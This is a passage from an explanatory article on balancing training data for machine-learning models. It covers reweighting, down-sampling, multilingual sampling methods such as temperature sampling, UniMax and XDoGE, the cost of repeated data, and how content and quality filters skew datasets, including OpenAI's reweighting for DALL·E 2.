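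Another way to limit the harm from discarding data is to do it only at the end. In last-layer retraining, the developer trains the whole network on most of the data, then freezes all but the final layer and retrains that layer on a small, balanced, held-out set. Only this second set has to be balanced, so the network can learn its internal features from many more examples of the larger groups. Hill and colleagues found that the method succeeds mainly because the second set is better balanced. When it had the same imbalance as the first, there was little or no gain. On CelebA, a network trained with class weights had very low worst-group accuracy, but retraining its last layer on class-balanced data raised this to about the level of the best down-sampled network. Average accuracy stayed similar whichever balancing method the first stage had used.

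### Do these results apply to language models?

Most of the networks in these experiments started from pre-trained models that were small by current standards. LaBonte and colleagues tested models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally did better on the worst group, with gains of up to 12 points among models that fitted all the training data and up to 40 points among those that didn't. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, larger models did no better or did worse. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* also cites a 2024 study in which fine-tuning pre-trained models on a small balanced dataset made them significantly more robust than fine-tuning on a large imbalanced one. That finding supports balancing the data, but it doesn't show that discarding data works better than weighting it.

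Pre-training a language model is different because the model doesn't fit every example. Developers typically train on most texts only once or a few times, and the next word is often impossible to predict with certainty. The loss therefore stays well above zero, and the example weights continue to matter.

Suppose the words "we eat dinner at" occur at the same rate in both groups' documents in the 10,000-document dataset. A's documents always continue with "six" and B's with "nine", and nothing earlier in a document reveals its group. Unless the model has memorised individual documents, it achieves the lowest loss by giving "nine" a probability of 10%, however many parameters it has. With weights of 0.556 for A and 5 for B, the best probability is 50%. More training brings the model's prediction closer to 50% and doesn't cancel the weights. If the earlier text reveals the group, for instance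 because it is in another language, a large enough model can learn both continuations. The weights then mainly affect how quickly it learns each one and how it divides its capacity between them.

The closest experimental evidence comes from Li and colleagues' translation models. Without a correction, the models remained poor at the scarce language pair. The effect of weighting didn't disappear during training, and weighting eventually achieved the same loss as oversampling. Too much oversampling led to overfitting through repetition. The study didn't compare weighting with down-sampling, and none of the other experiments did so for a language model trained from scratch in a single pass. The large advantage of down-sampling on CelebA is therefore weak evidence about pre-training. Discarding data may also have no downside in pre-training, since a developer with 20 trillion tokens from group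 A and enough computing power for only 5 trillion in total has to leave out most of A's text anyway.

Fine-tuning is closer to the classifier experiments, because developers often make several passes through a small dataset. Even then, the model may not fit every training example. LaBonte and colleagues' larger BERT models fitted all of them in CivilComments, but none of their BERT models did so on MultiNLI, which is somewhat smaller. A developer can check by comparing the model's accuracy on a scarce group's training examples with its accuracy on new examples from that group. If training accuracy is close to 100% and accuracy on new examples is much lower, the model has probably memorised the group's training examples, and increasing their weights is unlikely to help.

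## What does oversampling cost, and how are languages balanced?

The main drawback of oversampling is repetition. The model learns less from each pass through the same texts, and after enough passes it memorises them. Researchers have measured these effects best in multilingual language models, where the amount of text per language varies enormously. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant et al., 2023) reports that in mC4, a public collection of web text in about 100 languages, English has roughly 9.7 trillion characters, over 92,000 times as many as Yoruba, the language with the least text.

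Down-sampling avoids repetition and worked well in over-parameterised classifiers, but it isn't practical for balancing languages. If a developer cut every language to the size of Yoruba, fewer than 3 billion tokens would remain in total, whereas mT5, a multilingual model from 2021, trained on a trillion. If a trillion tokens were split equally among the languages, the model would go through the Yoruba text nearly 400 times. Developers therefore usually set each language's share somewhere between its natural share of the data and an equal share.

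### Temperature sampling

The usual compromise raises each language's share of the available text to a power between 0 and 1, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

q_i = p_i^α / Σ_j p_j^α

Here p_i is language i's share of the available text, q_i is its share in training, and α is the exponent. An exponent of 1 keeps the natural shares and an exponent of 0 makes all shares equal. Papers often give the temperature, which is 1/α, so a higher temperature means more equal shares.

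Suppose one language has 1,000 billion tokens and another has 10 billion, a ratio of 100 to 1. With an exponent of 0.3, the ratio in training is 100^0.3, or about 4 to 1, so the smaller language's share rises from 1% to 20%. A training run of 500 billion tokens then draws 100 billion from the smaller language, repeating its text ten times, but uses only 40% of the larger language's text. The table shows other exponents and, according to Chung and colleagues, models that used them.

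| Exponent (temperature) | Used by | Smaller language's share | Passes through its text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1) | | 1.0% | 0.5 |
| 0.7 (1.43) | mBERT, XLM-E | 3.8% | 1.9 |
| 0.5 (2) | XLM | 9.1% | 4.5 |
| 0.3 (3.33) | XLM-R, mT5 | 20.1% | 10 |
| 0 (infinite) | | 50% | 25 |

The method's weakness is that it applies the same exponent to every language. With an exponent of 0.3, a language with a thousandth as much text as another gets 1,000^0.7, or about 126, times as many passes. If a language with 10 billion tokens gets ten passes, one with 10 million gets more than 1,200. mT5's settings resulted in more than 100 passes through the smallest languages in mC4.

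### How much is a repeated text worth?

Whether ten passes are too many depends on how quickly repetition loses its value. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that saw 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion tokens once. From such runs they derived a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have taught the model as much:

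effective tokens = U + U × 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15)).

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and 15 is a constant estimated from the runs. For the language with 10 billion tokens, the formula gives:

| Passes | Tokens processed | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| 4 | 40 billion | 37 billion |
| 10 | 100 billion | 78 billion |
| 16 | 160 billion | 105 billion |
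| 100 | 1,000 billion | 160 billion |

*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that the loss started to rise when a model saw the same text too many times. This contradicts the earlier formula, which implies that further passes eventually become useless but never harmful. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen the loss rise, but left it out of the formula because they expected suitable regularisation to prevent it.

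In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared repeated runs directly with runs on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about 2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24 passes. That is four or five passes for a briefly trained model and about ten for one trained on 300 tokens per parameter. They could compare some of the repeated runs with a single pass over the same text, and about a quarter of those ended up worse than the single pass.

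Chai and Xiong found that a larger model benefited from fewer passes over the same amount of scarce text. With 1 billion distinct tokens, a model with 127 million parameters reached its lowest loss after about 15 passes, and one with 2 billion parameters after about four. These models are small and were trained without weight decay, a form of regularisation that reduces the harm from repetition. Larger models trained with weight decay may tolerate more passes than these results suggest.

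In all of these runs, the model repeated its entire dataset. A multilingual model repeats only its scarce languages and sees fresh text in the others, which makes a large difference. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained more than 2,000 models on mixtures of scarce and plentiful text, including limited amounts of German, French or Swahili mixed with unlimited English. The best number of passes through the scarce text reached 15 to 20. They suggest that the fresh English acts as a regulariser.

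The number of passes over a scarce language's data is a better guide to how much to oversample it than its share of training alone. The number of passes is that share times the total number of training tokens, divided by the number of tokens available in the language. With 50 million German tokens, the best share was 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one with 539 million. Both shares amount to about 20 passes, because the larger model trained on about five times as much text.

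So ten passes through the smaller language in the example are probably acceptable, while 1,200 through a tiny one are not. But Sedova and colleagues chose the best mix by the loss on the scarce language alone. A developer who also cares about English might use fewer passes, since each extra pass through German text replaces fresh English text.

Repetition also affects how well developers can plan a large model from small trial runs. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) tested formulas for predicting the loss of multilingual models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Accounting for repetition reduced the typical error from 0.32 to 0.17 for a model larger than those used to fit the formula.

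The timing of repetitions also matters. When Chai and Xiong showed a model each portion of text several times in a row, instead of once per pass, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte (a measure of how poorly a model predicts each byte of text). Reshuffling the portions within each pass changed the loss by less than 0.01. More predictable text, such as computer code, also tolerated fewer passes than books did. A scarce language whose web pages are mostly standard phrases may therefore need a lower cap on repetition than one with varied text.

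Developers can sometimes find more text instead of repeating what they have. Sedova and colleagues trained models on web pages that a quality filter had rated highly. After 30 billion training tokens, a model that kept repeating the top 1% of pages had a loss of 2.80, while one that used a larger set of slightly lower-rated pages had a loss of 2.33. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code could help as much as doubling the amount of text, even for tasks in ordinary language. But code can't supply the vocabulary of a language that has little text.

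### Can repeating a little text harm the whole model?

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 90% appeared only once and 10% came from a small set repeated many times. When that set was 0.1% the size of the training run and was repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did only about as well on new text as one with half as many parameters.

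The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repetitions. A large set repeated only a few times does little harm, and so does a tiny set repeated many thousands of times. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the worst case is a set small enough to memorise but large enough that memorising it uses up much of the model's capacity. The damage peaked at about the point where the loss on the repeated text approached zero, which supports this explanation.

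Repeated training text harmed some abilities far more than it harmed average performance. One test gave the models a paragraph from *Harry Potter* 11 times in a row, so that a model could predict the later copies from the earlier ones. When repeated text made up 3% of the training tokens, the worst number of repetitions reduced performance on this test to that of a model a third of the size. On ordinary text, the drop in performance was equivalent to at most a 15% reduction in model size.

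*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) confirmed that intermediate numbers of repetitions do the most harm. When 10% of training tokens came from repeated text, the most harmful number of repetitions wasted about a third of the computing power at the largest scale. For larger models, the most harmful combination was fewer repetitions of a larger set of text. Chai and Xiong tested milder repetition, with half the training tokens coming from repeated text. Two passes over that text had almost no effect on the loss, while eight passes raised it by about 0.03 bits per byte in a model with 45 million parameters and by slightly less in one with 1.2 billion.

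In these experiments, the repeated text was of the same kind as the fresh text, so repeating it had no benefit to offset the harm. But repeated Yoruba text teaches the model Yoruba, which it would otherwise hardly learn. Still, the results suggest that the harm from excessive repetition can spread to other languages. If a developer added a language with 10 million tokens to the earlier example and kept the exponent at 0.3, that language would take up about 2.5% of the training run, close to the 3% in the test with *Harry Potter*.

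### Memorisation and privacy

A model that has memorised a text can reproduce it word for word. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the average loss is 2 per token, the chance that the model reproduces the next 50 tokens of a passage exactly is about e^(−100), which is practically zero. If repetition lowers the average loss to 0.01, the chance is e^(−0.5), or about 61%.

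Chung and colleagues warn that heavy oversampling makes a model more likely to memorise private or sensitive content, and that larger models have more capacity to do so. They didn't measure how often their models reproduced training text, so the size of the risk in multilingual models remains unclear.

The risk falls mainly on the people oversampling is meant to help. In some *XDoGE* experiments, Lacunza, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues (2025) trained models on up to 450 passes through their Galician text but on no more than 30% of their English text. If the Galician text included a forum post with someone's phone number, a model could have been trained on that post 450 times, compared with at most once for a similar post in English.

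Duplicates multiply the repetition that oversampling causes. If a post appears on five websites and the training run makes ten passes over data in its language, the model trains on that post 50 times. Lacunza and colleagues removed exact duplicates before training to better control repetition. This doesn't remove copies with small differences, such as the same post with a new date.

### Would weighting the loss avoid the repetition?

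A developer could keep the natural mix and give texts in the smaller language a larger weight, about 20 in the two-language example. This would avoid repeating those texts, but a run of 500 billion tokens at the natural shares draws only 5 billion from the smaller language, so the model would train on only half of that language's text.

Weighting would also make training much noisier. The formula that gave 2.78 for the 10,000-document dataset gives an average squared size of the adjustments of 4.7 for weights equivalent to an exponent of 0.3, and 25.5 for weights equivalent to equal shares. With oversampling, it stays at 1. Li and colleagues prove that the gap between the two methods widens as the target shares move further from the natural ones.

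Oversampling helps a model learn scarce languages quickly, but it can also make the model overfit them. When Li and colleagues trained a model to translate English into French and Romanian, strong oversampling led it to overfit the scarce Romanian data before it had finished learning French. They therefore proposed Cooldown, which starts with a temperature of 5 and switches to natural shares halfway through training. The model still learns the scarce languages quickly at first, but mostly stops repeating their data before it overfits.

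Cooldown was tested on a language model trained on four languages from mC4. The table shows the loss on new text. DoReMi first trains small models to find good proportions for the training data.

| Method | English (2,733 billion tokens) | Italian (162 billion) | Chinese (39 billion) | Swahili (1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shares | 2.67 | 3.10 | 4.23 | 4.09 |
| Temperature of 5 | 2.91 | 3.01 | 3.14 | 3.12 |
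| Nearly equal shares | 3.02 | 2.88 | 2.76 | 3.01 |
| UniMax | 2.98 | 2.91 | 2.85 | 3.06 |
| DoReMi | 2.89 | 2.63 | 2.51 | 2.89 |
| Cooldown | 2.75 | 2.63 | 2.56 | 2.94 |

Cooldown came close to DoReMi in the three smaller languages and did better in English, without training extra models. Oversampling early also worked better than oversampling late in a translation test. However, lowering the temperature more gradually did worse than the single switch, which suggests that the result depends on details of the schedule that nobody can yet predict.

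### UniMax: a limit on repetitions

UniMax, which Chung and colleagues propose, directly limits how often each language's data is repeated. The developer sets a total number of training tokens and a maximum number of passes over each language's data. The method then goes through the languages from smallest to largest, each time dividing the remaining tokens equally among the languages that have not yet received any. The current language gets this equal share unless that would require more than the maximum number of passes, in which case it gets only enough tokens for the maximum.

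Suppose four languages have 1,000 billion, 300 billion, 10 billion and 10 million tokens. The developer trains on 500 billion tokens in total, with at most four passes over any language's data. An equal split would give each language 125 billion tokens, but the two smallest reach the four-pass limit at 40 billion and 40 million. The two largest split the remaining tokens, about 460 billion, equally.

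| Text available | Temperature sampling, exponent 0.3 | UniMax, at most four passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 billion tokens | 253 billion (0.25 passes) | 230 billion (0.23 passes) |
| 300 billion | 176 billion (0.59 passes) | 230 billion (0.77 passes) |
| 10 billion | 63 billion (6.3 passes) | 40 billion (4 passes) |
| 10 million | 8 billion (799 passes) | 40 million (4 passes) |

Chung and colleagues tested UniMax on models with up to 13 billion parameters. With temperature sampling at an exponent of 0.3, the loss on new Yoruba text showed no clear overfitting in the smallest of three models, slight overfitting in the next and obvious overfitting in the largest. The smallest also overfitted in a longer run. Models trained with UniMax showed no sign of overfitting.

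The improvement on actual tasks was smaller. On TyDi QA, a set of questions in nine languages, one of the models in the longer run scored 83.1 with UniMax, 82.8 with an exponent of 0.3 and 81.2 with natural shares. Most of these experiments allowed only one pass over the text, so UniMax did not repeat any of it. In a shorter run, the score fell slightly from 82.2 with one pass to 81.5 with five and 81.8 with ten. A limit of one pass is less attractive for a long run, because Yoruba would make up only about 0.003% of a trillion tokens.

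In Li and colleagues' comparison, UniMax did worse than Cooldown in all four languages. But they describe UniMax as oversampling scarce languages early and then dropping them, whereas the original method, from Chung and colleagues, calculates fixed shares for the whole run. The comparison may therefore be weak evidence about the original.

UniMax also assumes that languages should count equally where the data allows. Chung and colleagues mention an alternative that counts every speaker equally, which would give English far more weight than Yoruba.

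### XDoGE: learning the weights

Neither temperature sampling nor UniMax takes into account that languages can help each other. A model that learns Spanish also learns something about Galician. XDoGE, which Lacunza and colleagues published in December 2025, tries to measure such effects for English, Spanish, Portuguese, Catalan, Galician and Basque:

1. The developer splits the text into 12 sources, Wikipedia and other web pages in each language, and gives them equal weights.
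2. A small model trains on the mix. At each step, the method calculates the direction in which each source would move the model's parameters and compares it with the combined direction of all 12.
3. Sources that agree more with the combined direction gain weight, because learning from them also tends to help with the others. The method then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Any weight below 2% goes up to 2%, and the other sources give up the difference in proportion to their weights.
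5. The developer averages the weights from several small models, adds up the two sources for each language, and trains the full-size model with the resulting shares.

Without the minimum in the fourth step, a source whose weight falls close to zero supplies almost no text, so its weight can't recover. One small model trained without the minimum gave Basque 50% of the weight and Catalan 4%. With the minimum, the largest of the small models gave every language between 14% and 19%.

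Those shares are close to the 16.7% each language would get in an equal split, so large improvements over an equal split were unlikely. The table shows average scores on IberoBench, a collection of tests in these languages.

| Model | Equal shares | XDoGE |
|---|---|---|
| 250 million parameters, from scratch | 39.55 | 40.50 |
| 500 million parameters, from scratch | 40.65 | 40.95 |
| 900 million parameters, from scratch | 39.99 | 39.60 |
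| Salamandra-2b, further pre-training | 44.89 | 45.19 |

A second, slightly different set of XDoGE weights did worse than equal shares in two of the three models trained from scratch. Using XDoGE weights for further pre-training of Salamandra-2b, an existing multilingual model, gave a small but statistically significant gain. Equal shares did not improve on the model's original score of 44.95. Performance with equal shares also began to decline clearly after 40,000 to 60,000 training steps, while performance with XDoGE declined only slightly after 60,000 to 80,000.

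Lacunza and colleagues acknowledge that the small models are trained on too little data to capture the effects of scarcity and repetition. XDoGE therefore estimates which languages help the model learn others, but the developer still has to decide how many times each language's data can be repeated without harming the model.

### What do recent models disclose?

Some developers of recent models publish enough detail to reconstruct their training mix. The Salamandra models cover 35 European languages and code, and their developers doubled the share of Iberian languages. For IberianLLM-7B, a newer model, Lacunza and colleagues kept mainly the Iberian languages, English and code. They replaced part of the English text with a smaller, higher-quality collection, which brought English closer to Spanish in size. They trained on the whole dataset three times, without oversampling the Iberian languages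 further.

IberianLLM-7B scored about 96% as high as Salamandra-7b on Iberian tasks after training on a fifth as much distinct text. It trained on about 200 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio, by Chai and Xiong's formula, repeated text would lose half its value only after about ten passes. Three passes should therefore have reduced the text's value only slightly, if the formula holds for a model so much larger than theirs.

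For the German–English model mentioned at the start, the developers list each source's size and number of repetitions, which is the most useful kind of disclosure. A statement that developers doubled a language's share is harder to interpret, because it could mean two passes over the data instead of one, or 40 instead of 20. The risks of overfitting and memorisation are very different in those two cases.

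### Does adding languages harm English?

Many researchers believe that a model of a given size gets worse at each language once it is trained on too many, an effect known since 2020 as the curse of multilinguality. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) dispute that the number of languages is the cause. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, keeping English at 40% and varying the number of other languages.

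| Other languages | English loss, natural shares | English loss, temperature of 3.3 | English test score, natural shares | English test score, temperature of 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 50.1% | 43.2% |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 49.3% | 43.8% |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 49.6% | 42.1% |

Adding 375 languages at their natural shares had no clear effect on English performance, but this result is limited because the added languages are the scarcest and make up little of the mix. When temperature sampling increased their share, English performance became slightly worse. Foroutan and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of much of the text in very scarce languages. Chung and colleagues report that only 40% of the documents in the Marathi part of mC4 were well-formed Marathi, and half were in other languages.

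The test scores are harder to explain. Even with 25 languages, models trained with temperature sampling scored about 7 percentage points lower than those trained on natural shares, although their English losses were almost the same. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English benefits from related languages such as German and French, which have larger natural shares, but that benefit should also have lowered the English loss.

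Part of the disagreement is about what stays fixed when the mix changes. In another experiment, Foroutan and colleagues kept the total at 100 billion tokens and raised the share of English. Performance in the other languages started to fall once English exceeded about 40%. When they instead kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English, performance in those languages hardly fell, even when English made up 60% of the mix. In these models, more English hurt the other languages mainly by replacing their training text, and much less by taking up space in the model.

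Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the English loss rose from 2.67 to 3.02 when English went from its natural share to a nearly equal one. The effect on practical tasks may be smaller. In Chung and colleagues' largest models, English made up 47.7% of training with natural shares and 1% with UniMax, yet the first model was only about 1% better at answering English questions. They think English benefited from what the model learned in other languages. Both models also had further training on question answering, which may have narrowed the gap.

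Adding languages seems to do even less harm after pre-training. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) reports that adding languages to the later training of Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models generally improved results or left them unchanged, and that languages with little data gained the most. The only clear decline was on one of two tasks, in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters). Its performance in well-resourced languages improved with up to four training languages, then fell slightly as more were added. The models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters showed no such decline.

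## Can reweighting undo the bias that data filters add?

Developers usually filter out pages or images that look sexual, toxic or badly written before they decide how much data to take from each language or group. These filters remove more from some groups than from others. Reweighting can bring the groups' shares back to roughly what they were before filtering, as OpenAI found when it prepared the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2. But those earlier shares may already have been very unequal, and reweighting can't bring back the examples the filter removed.

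### Filters for sexual and toxic content

The simplest filter is a list of banned words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines C4, a collection of English web text whose developers discarded every document containing a word from such a list. The list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Only about 31% of the discarded documents belonged to largely sexual clusters. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics.

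The dialect figures are rough, because they come from a classifier trained on tweets. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to check C4 texts that the same classifier had assigned to the dialect. Even among texts the classifier rated at least 90% likely to be in the dialect, the speakers found features of it in only 23%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or artists' names.

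Filters also differ in which groups they affect. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to web pages that mention people listed in Wikidata, a public database. The table shows the share of mentions that four of the filters removed. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts. "Post-colonial" includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

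| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women | Women's share of remaining mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 21.5% |
| List of mostly sexual words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% | 21.2% |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 21.4% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% | 24.7% |

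The word list removed mentions of women almost twice as often as mentions of men, but it removed so little that women's share hardly changed. The two quality filters in the last rows changed that share more, in the opposite direction. The losses can still matter for particular subjects. Among Western women, the word list and the toxicity classifiers removed pornographic actors more often than any other occupation.

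In a 2026 audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues found larger differences for the same word list. They studied sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The word list had flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For women and men, the figures were 61.4% and 47.3%, while the other three filters flagged sentences about either group at similar rates. These percentages don't apply to web text in general, because the sample excluded sentences that no filter had flagged.

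The researchers also asked two linguistics students to review 500 sentences, many chosen because automated systems disagreed about them. The students would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged. Two people can't represent the range of opinion about what is harmful, but the result suggests that much of what such filters remove is harmless.

### Filters for quality

A quality filter typically scores how closely a text resembles sources that the developer considers good. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3. The filter compares web pages with Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. They applied it to 910,000 articles from US high-school newspapers. With other factors held constant, the average score was about 7 percentage points lower in a fully rural county than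 in a fully urban one, and 1 point higher where local home values were twice as high. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. News from reliable and unreliable outlets scored about the same, so the scores were no guide to accuracy either.

In *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues tested ten filters on pages from 10.3 million websites whose creators describe themselves. One filter, meant to keep only English text, removed pages associated with Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages associated with Northern Europe, partly because some of the Eastern Asian pages mix English with another language. Discarding the 10% of pages that scored lowest on a GPT-3-style quality filter removed 33% of the pages by home inspectors, a loss that a developer who checked only race and gender would have missed.

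### OpenAI's filters for DALL·E 2

In 2022, OpenAI described how it had filtered violent and sexual images out of the hundreds of millions of captioned images used to train DALL·E 2. It set the filters to catch nearly all such images, even if that meant many false alarms. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

To test the filters' effect, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. When asked for "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, while the filtered model produced almost only men. OpenAI suggested two causes. The original images may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, and the filters may have been more likely to misjudge images of women.

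OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. These figures don't measure how many women appear in the images or in those a model generates. The shift is also modest. If the two words had been equally common at first, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to 47.8% of their combined uses. That drop alone seems too small to take images of chief executives from mostly male to almost all male. The filters may have removed a much larger share of the women from some kinds of images than from others, or the model may have exaggerated the imbalance.

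### How a classifier can supply the weights

To correct the bias, OpenAI weighted the images that passed the filters so that, as a whole, they resembled the unfiltered dataset. This is the usual rule, with the unfiltered data as the target distribution. It is hard to apply here because nobody knows how common each kind of image is in either dataset.

A classifier can estimate the ratio. The developer draws equal numbers of images from the two datasets and trains the classifier to predict which dataset an image came from. Let U be how common a kind of image is in the unfiltered data and F how common it is in the filtered data. The probability that such an image came from the unfiltered data is then p = U/(U + F), and the probability that it came from the filtered data is 1 − p = F/(U + F). Dividing one by the other gives the weight:

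p / (1 − p) = U / F.

An image with p = 0.8 therefore gets a weight of 4. OpenAI illustrates the problem with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs, from which a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. An ideal classifier would give these weights:

| | Unfiltered share | Filtered share | p | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 50% | 66.7% | 0.43 | 0.75 | 50% |
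| Dogs | 50% | 33.3% | 0.60 | 1.5 | 50% |

Each dog counts twice as much as each cat, which exactly offsets the filter.

The method needs no group labels, only a record of which dataset each image came from, which the developer always has. If the filter removed many harmless photographs of women on beaches, the classifier learns that such photographs are more typical of the unfiltered data, and the remaining ones get larger weights. Nobody has to suspect beforehand that beach photographs are a problem. But the method guarantees nothing about any particular group, so the developer still has to check the groups that matter.

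Reweighting doesn't work if the classifier learns exactly which images the filter removes. If the filter removes 5% of images, each remaining image is slightly more common in the filtered dataset, by a factor of 1/0.95, so they all get the same weight of 0.95 and the balance of the dataset doesn't change. A classifier that only guesses doesn't help either, because it gives every image a weight of 1. The classifier has to recognise broad kinds of images without predicting which individual images the filter would remove. OpenAI used a simple linear classifier on top of a small version of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

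After OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, its images were much closer to the unfiltered model's on the prompts where the company had noticed bias. OpenAI also counted the caption words again, this time multiplying each use by its image's weight. The frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values, and the changes caused by filtering shrank for most, but not all, of the words OpenAI checked. The captions provide a fairly independent check because the filters and the weights used only the images.

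### What the weights leave uncorrected

Even a perfect correction would only restore the bias of the original data. The unfiltered model already produced mostly men for "a ceo", and OpenAI says correcting this was outside the scope of the work.

Undoing a filter's effect can still leave a large bias, as a later study of another image filter shows. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) tested a common method that uses CLIP to keep the 30% of images that best match their captions. Among images in which software detected a single face, there were 42.1% more male than female faces before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. Weights that undid the filter's effect would bring the surplus back to 42.1%. To reach equal numbers, the developer would have to make equality the target and know or estimate the gender of the people in the images.

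Text datasets have the same problem. By Deas and colleagues' count, documents in African American English made up 0.11% of C4 before its developers applied the word list and 0.07% afterwards. Reweighting to undo the list's effect would only return the dialect to 0.11%, still a tiny share.

Reweighting cannot restore content that a filter removed entirely. C4's blocklist included "sex", so its filter removed every document containing that word, from pornography to guides to sex education.

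The same gap can occur within a group. Given Dodge and colleagues' removal rates, weights of 1.72 (1/0.58) for African American English and 1.07 (1/0.938) for White-aligned English would restore the dialects' shares. But Deas and colleagues found that the word list had also changed which features of African American English were common. Sentences without a form of "to be", such as "he running", were the most frequent feature before filtering but much less prominent afterwards. Annotators judged 51% of the remaining texts in which they recognised the dialect unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were social media posts by companies. A larger weight on the dialect would also increase the influence of these imitations.

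Strong filters make the bias harder to correct by reweighting. FineWeb-Edu contains educational pages selected from the larger FineWeb dataset. The classifier labeled 0.03% of documents in FineWeb as African American English, but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. To restore the original share, each of the 15,907 remaining documents with that label would need a weight of about 33, and many of them are probably not in the dialect.

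Another reason OpenAI's method would be a poor choice here is that its classifier doesn't separate the changes the developer wanted from the unwanted ones, so it would also give large weights to the pages that look least educational. Weights based on dialect alone would avoid this, but they require dialect labels. OpenAI's method is better suited to filters that remove a small part of the data, as OpenAI's filter did, than to filters meant to change most of it.

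### Less selective filters

For its next image generator, OpenAI changed the filters themselves. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company made its broad filters for sexual and violent images less selective and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery. This gave it more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women. The system card gives no figures for either effect.

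A better filter can recover images that reweighting can't. If a filter wrongly removes 14 of 100 photographs of women, reweighting makes the other 86 count more, while a better filter brings back some of the 14, with their own poses, settings and people. But a better filter doesn't correct bias in the original data either. In early tests, DALL·E 3's images of people were mostly of White, young women, and OpenAI responded by having ChatGPT add more varied descriptions of people to users' prompts.

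Less selective filters may also let more harmful images through. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such images by training the same image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. They then gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them designed to produce unsafe images.

| Unsafe images in the training data | Unsafe images among the outputs |
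|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

On ordinary prompts, about 1% of outputs were unsafe whatever the training data contained. A slightly looser filter should therefore make little difference to most users, but it makes deliberate misuse easier.

Reweighting carries a similar risk. Friedrich and colleagues reached the two highest shares by repeating unsafe images, and giving an image a large weight has much the same effect as repeating it. Unsafe images that a filter misses probably resemble the ones it catches, so OpenAI's method would tend to give them large weights. If they made up 0.5% of the filtered data and had a weight of 4, while other images had a weight of about 1, they would carry about 2% of the total weight. OpenAI did not report whether reweighting made its model produce more sexual or violent images.

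### What other developers have disclosed

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and found few attempts to limit the effects of filtering on minorities. One exception was Dolma, an open dataset whose developers tested their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English.

Some developers still prefer strict filters. *MONET* (2026), which presents a dataset for training image generators, removed an image if any one of several classifiers flagged it, and accepted that this would discard some harmless images. Under this rule, if one classifier wrongly flags many images of women, the others can't correct it. Safety filtering removed only 2.1% of images overall, but the share removed could be much larger for a small group.

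Developers can also train the filter on more varied data. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) tested a filter that keeps the 10% of documents with the highest scores for educational content. When the filter's training data covered many languages, the language models did about as well on two tests for cultural bias as models trained with a filter built for multilingual data from the start. When the filter had learned only from English, an 8-billion-parameter model did worse on one of the tests, CulturalBench, but a 1-billion-parameter model did not. A developer who tested the filter only on a small model could therefore have missed the problem.

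## Does balancing the data make a classifier fair?

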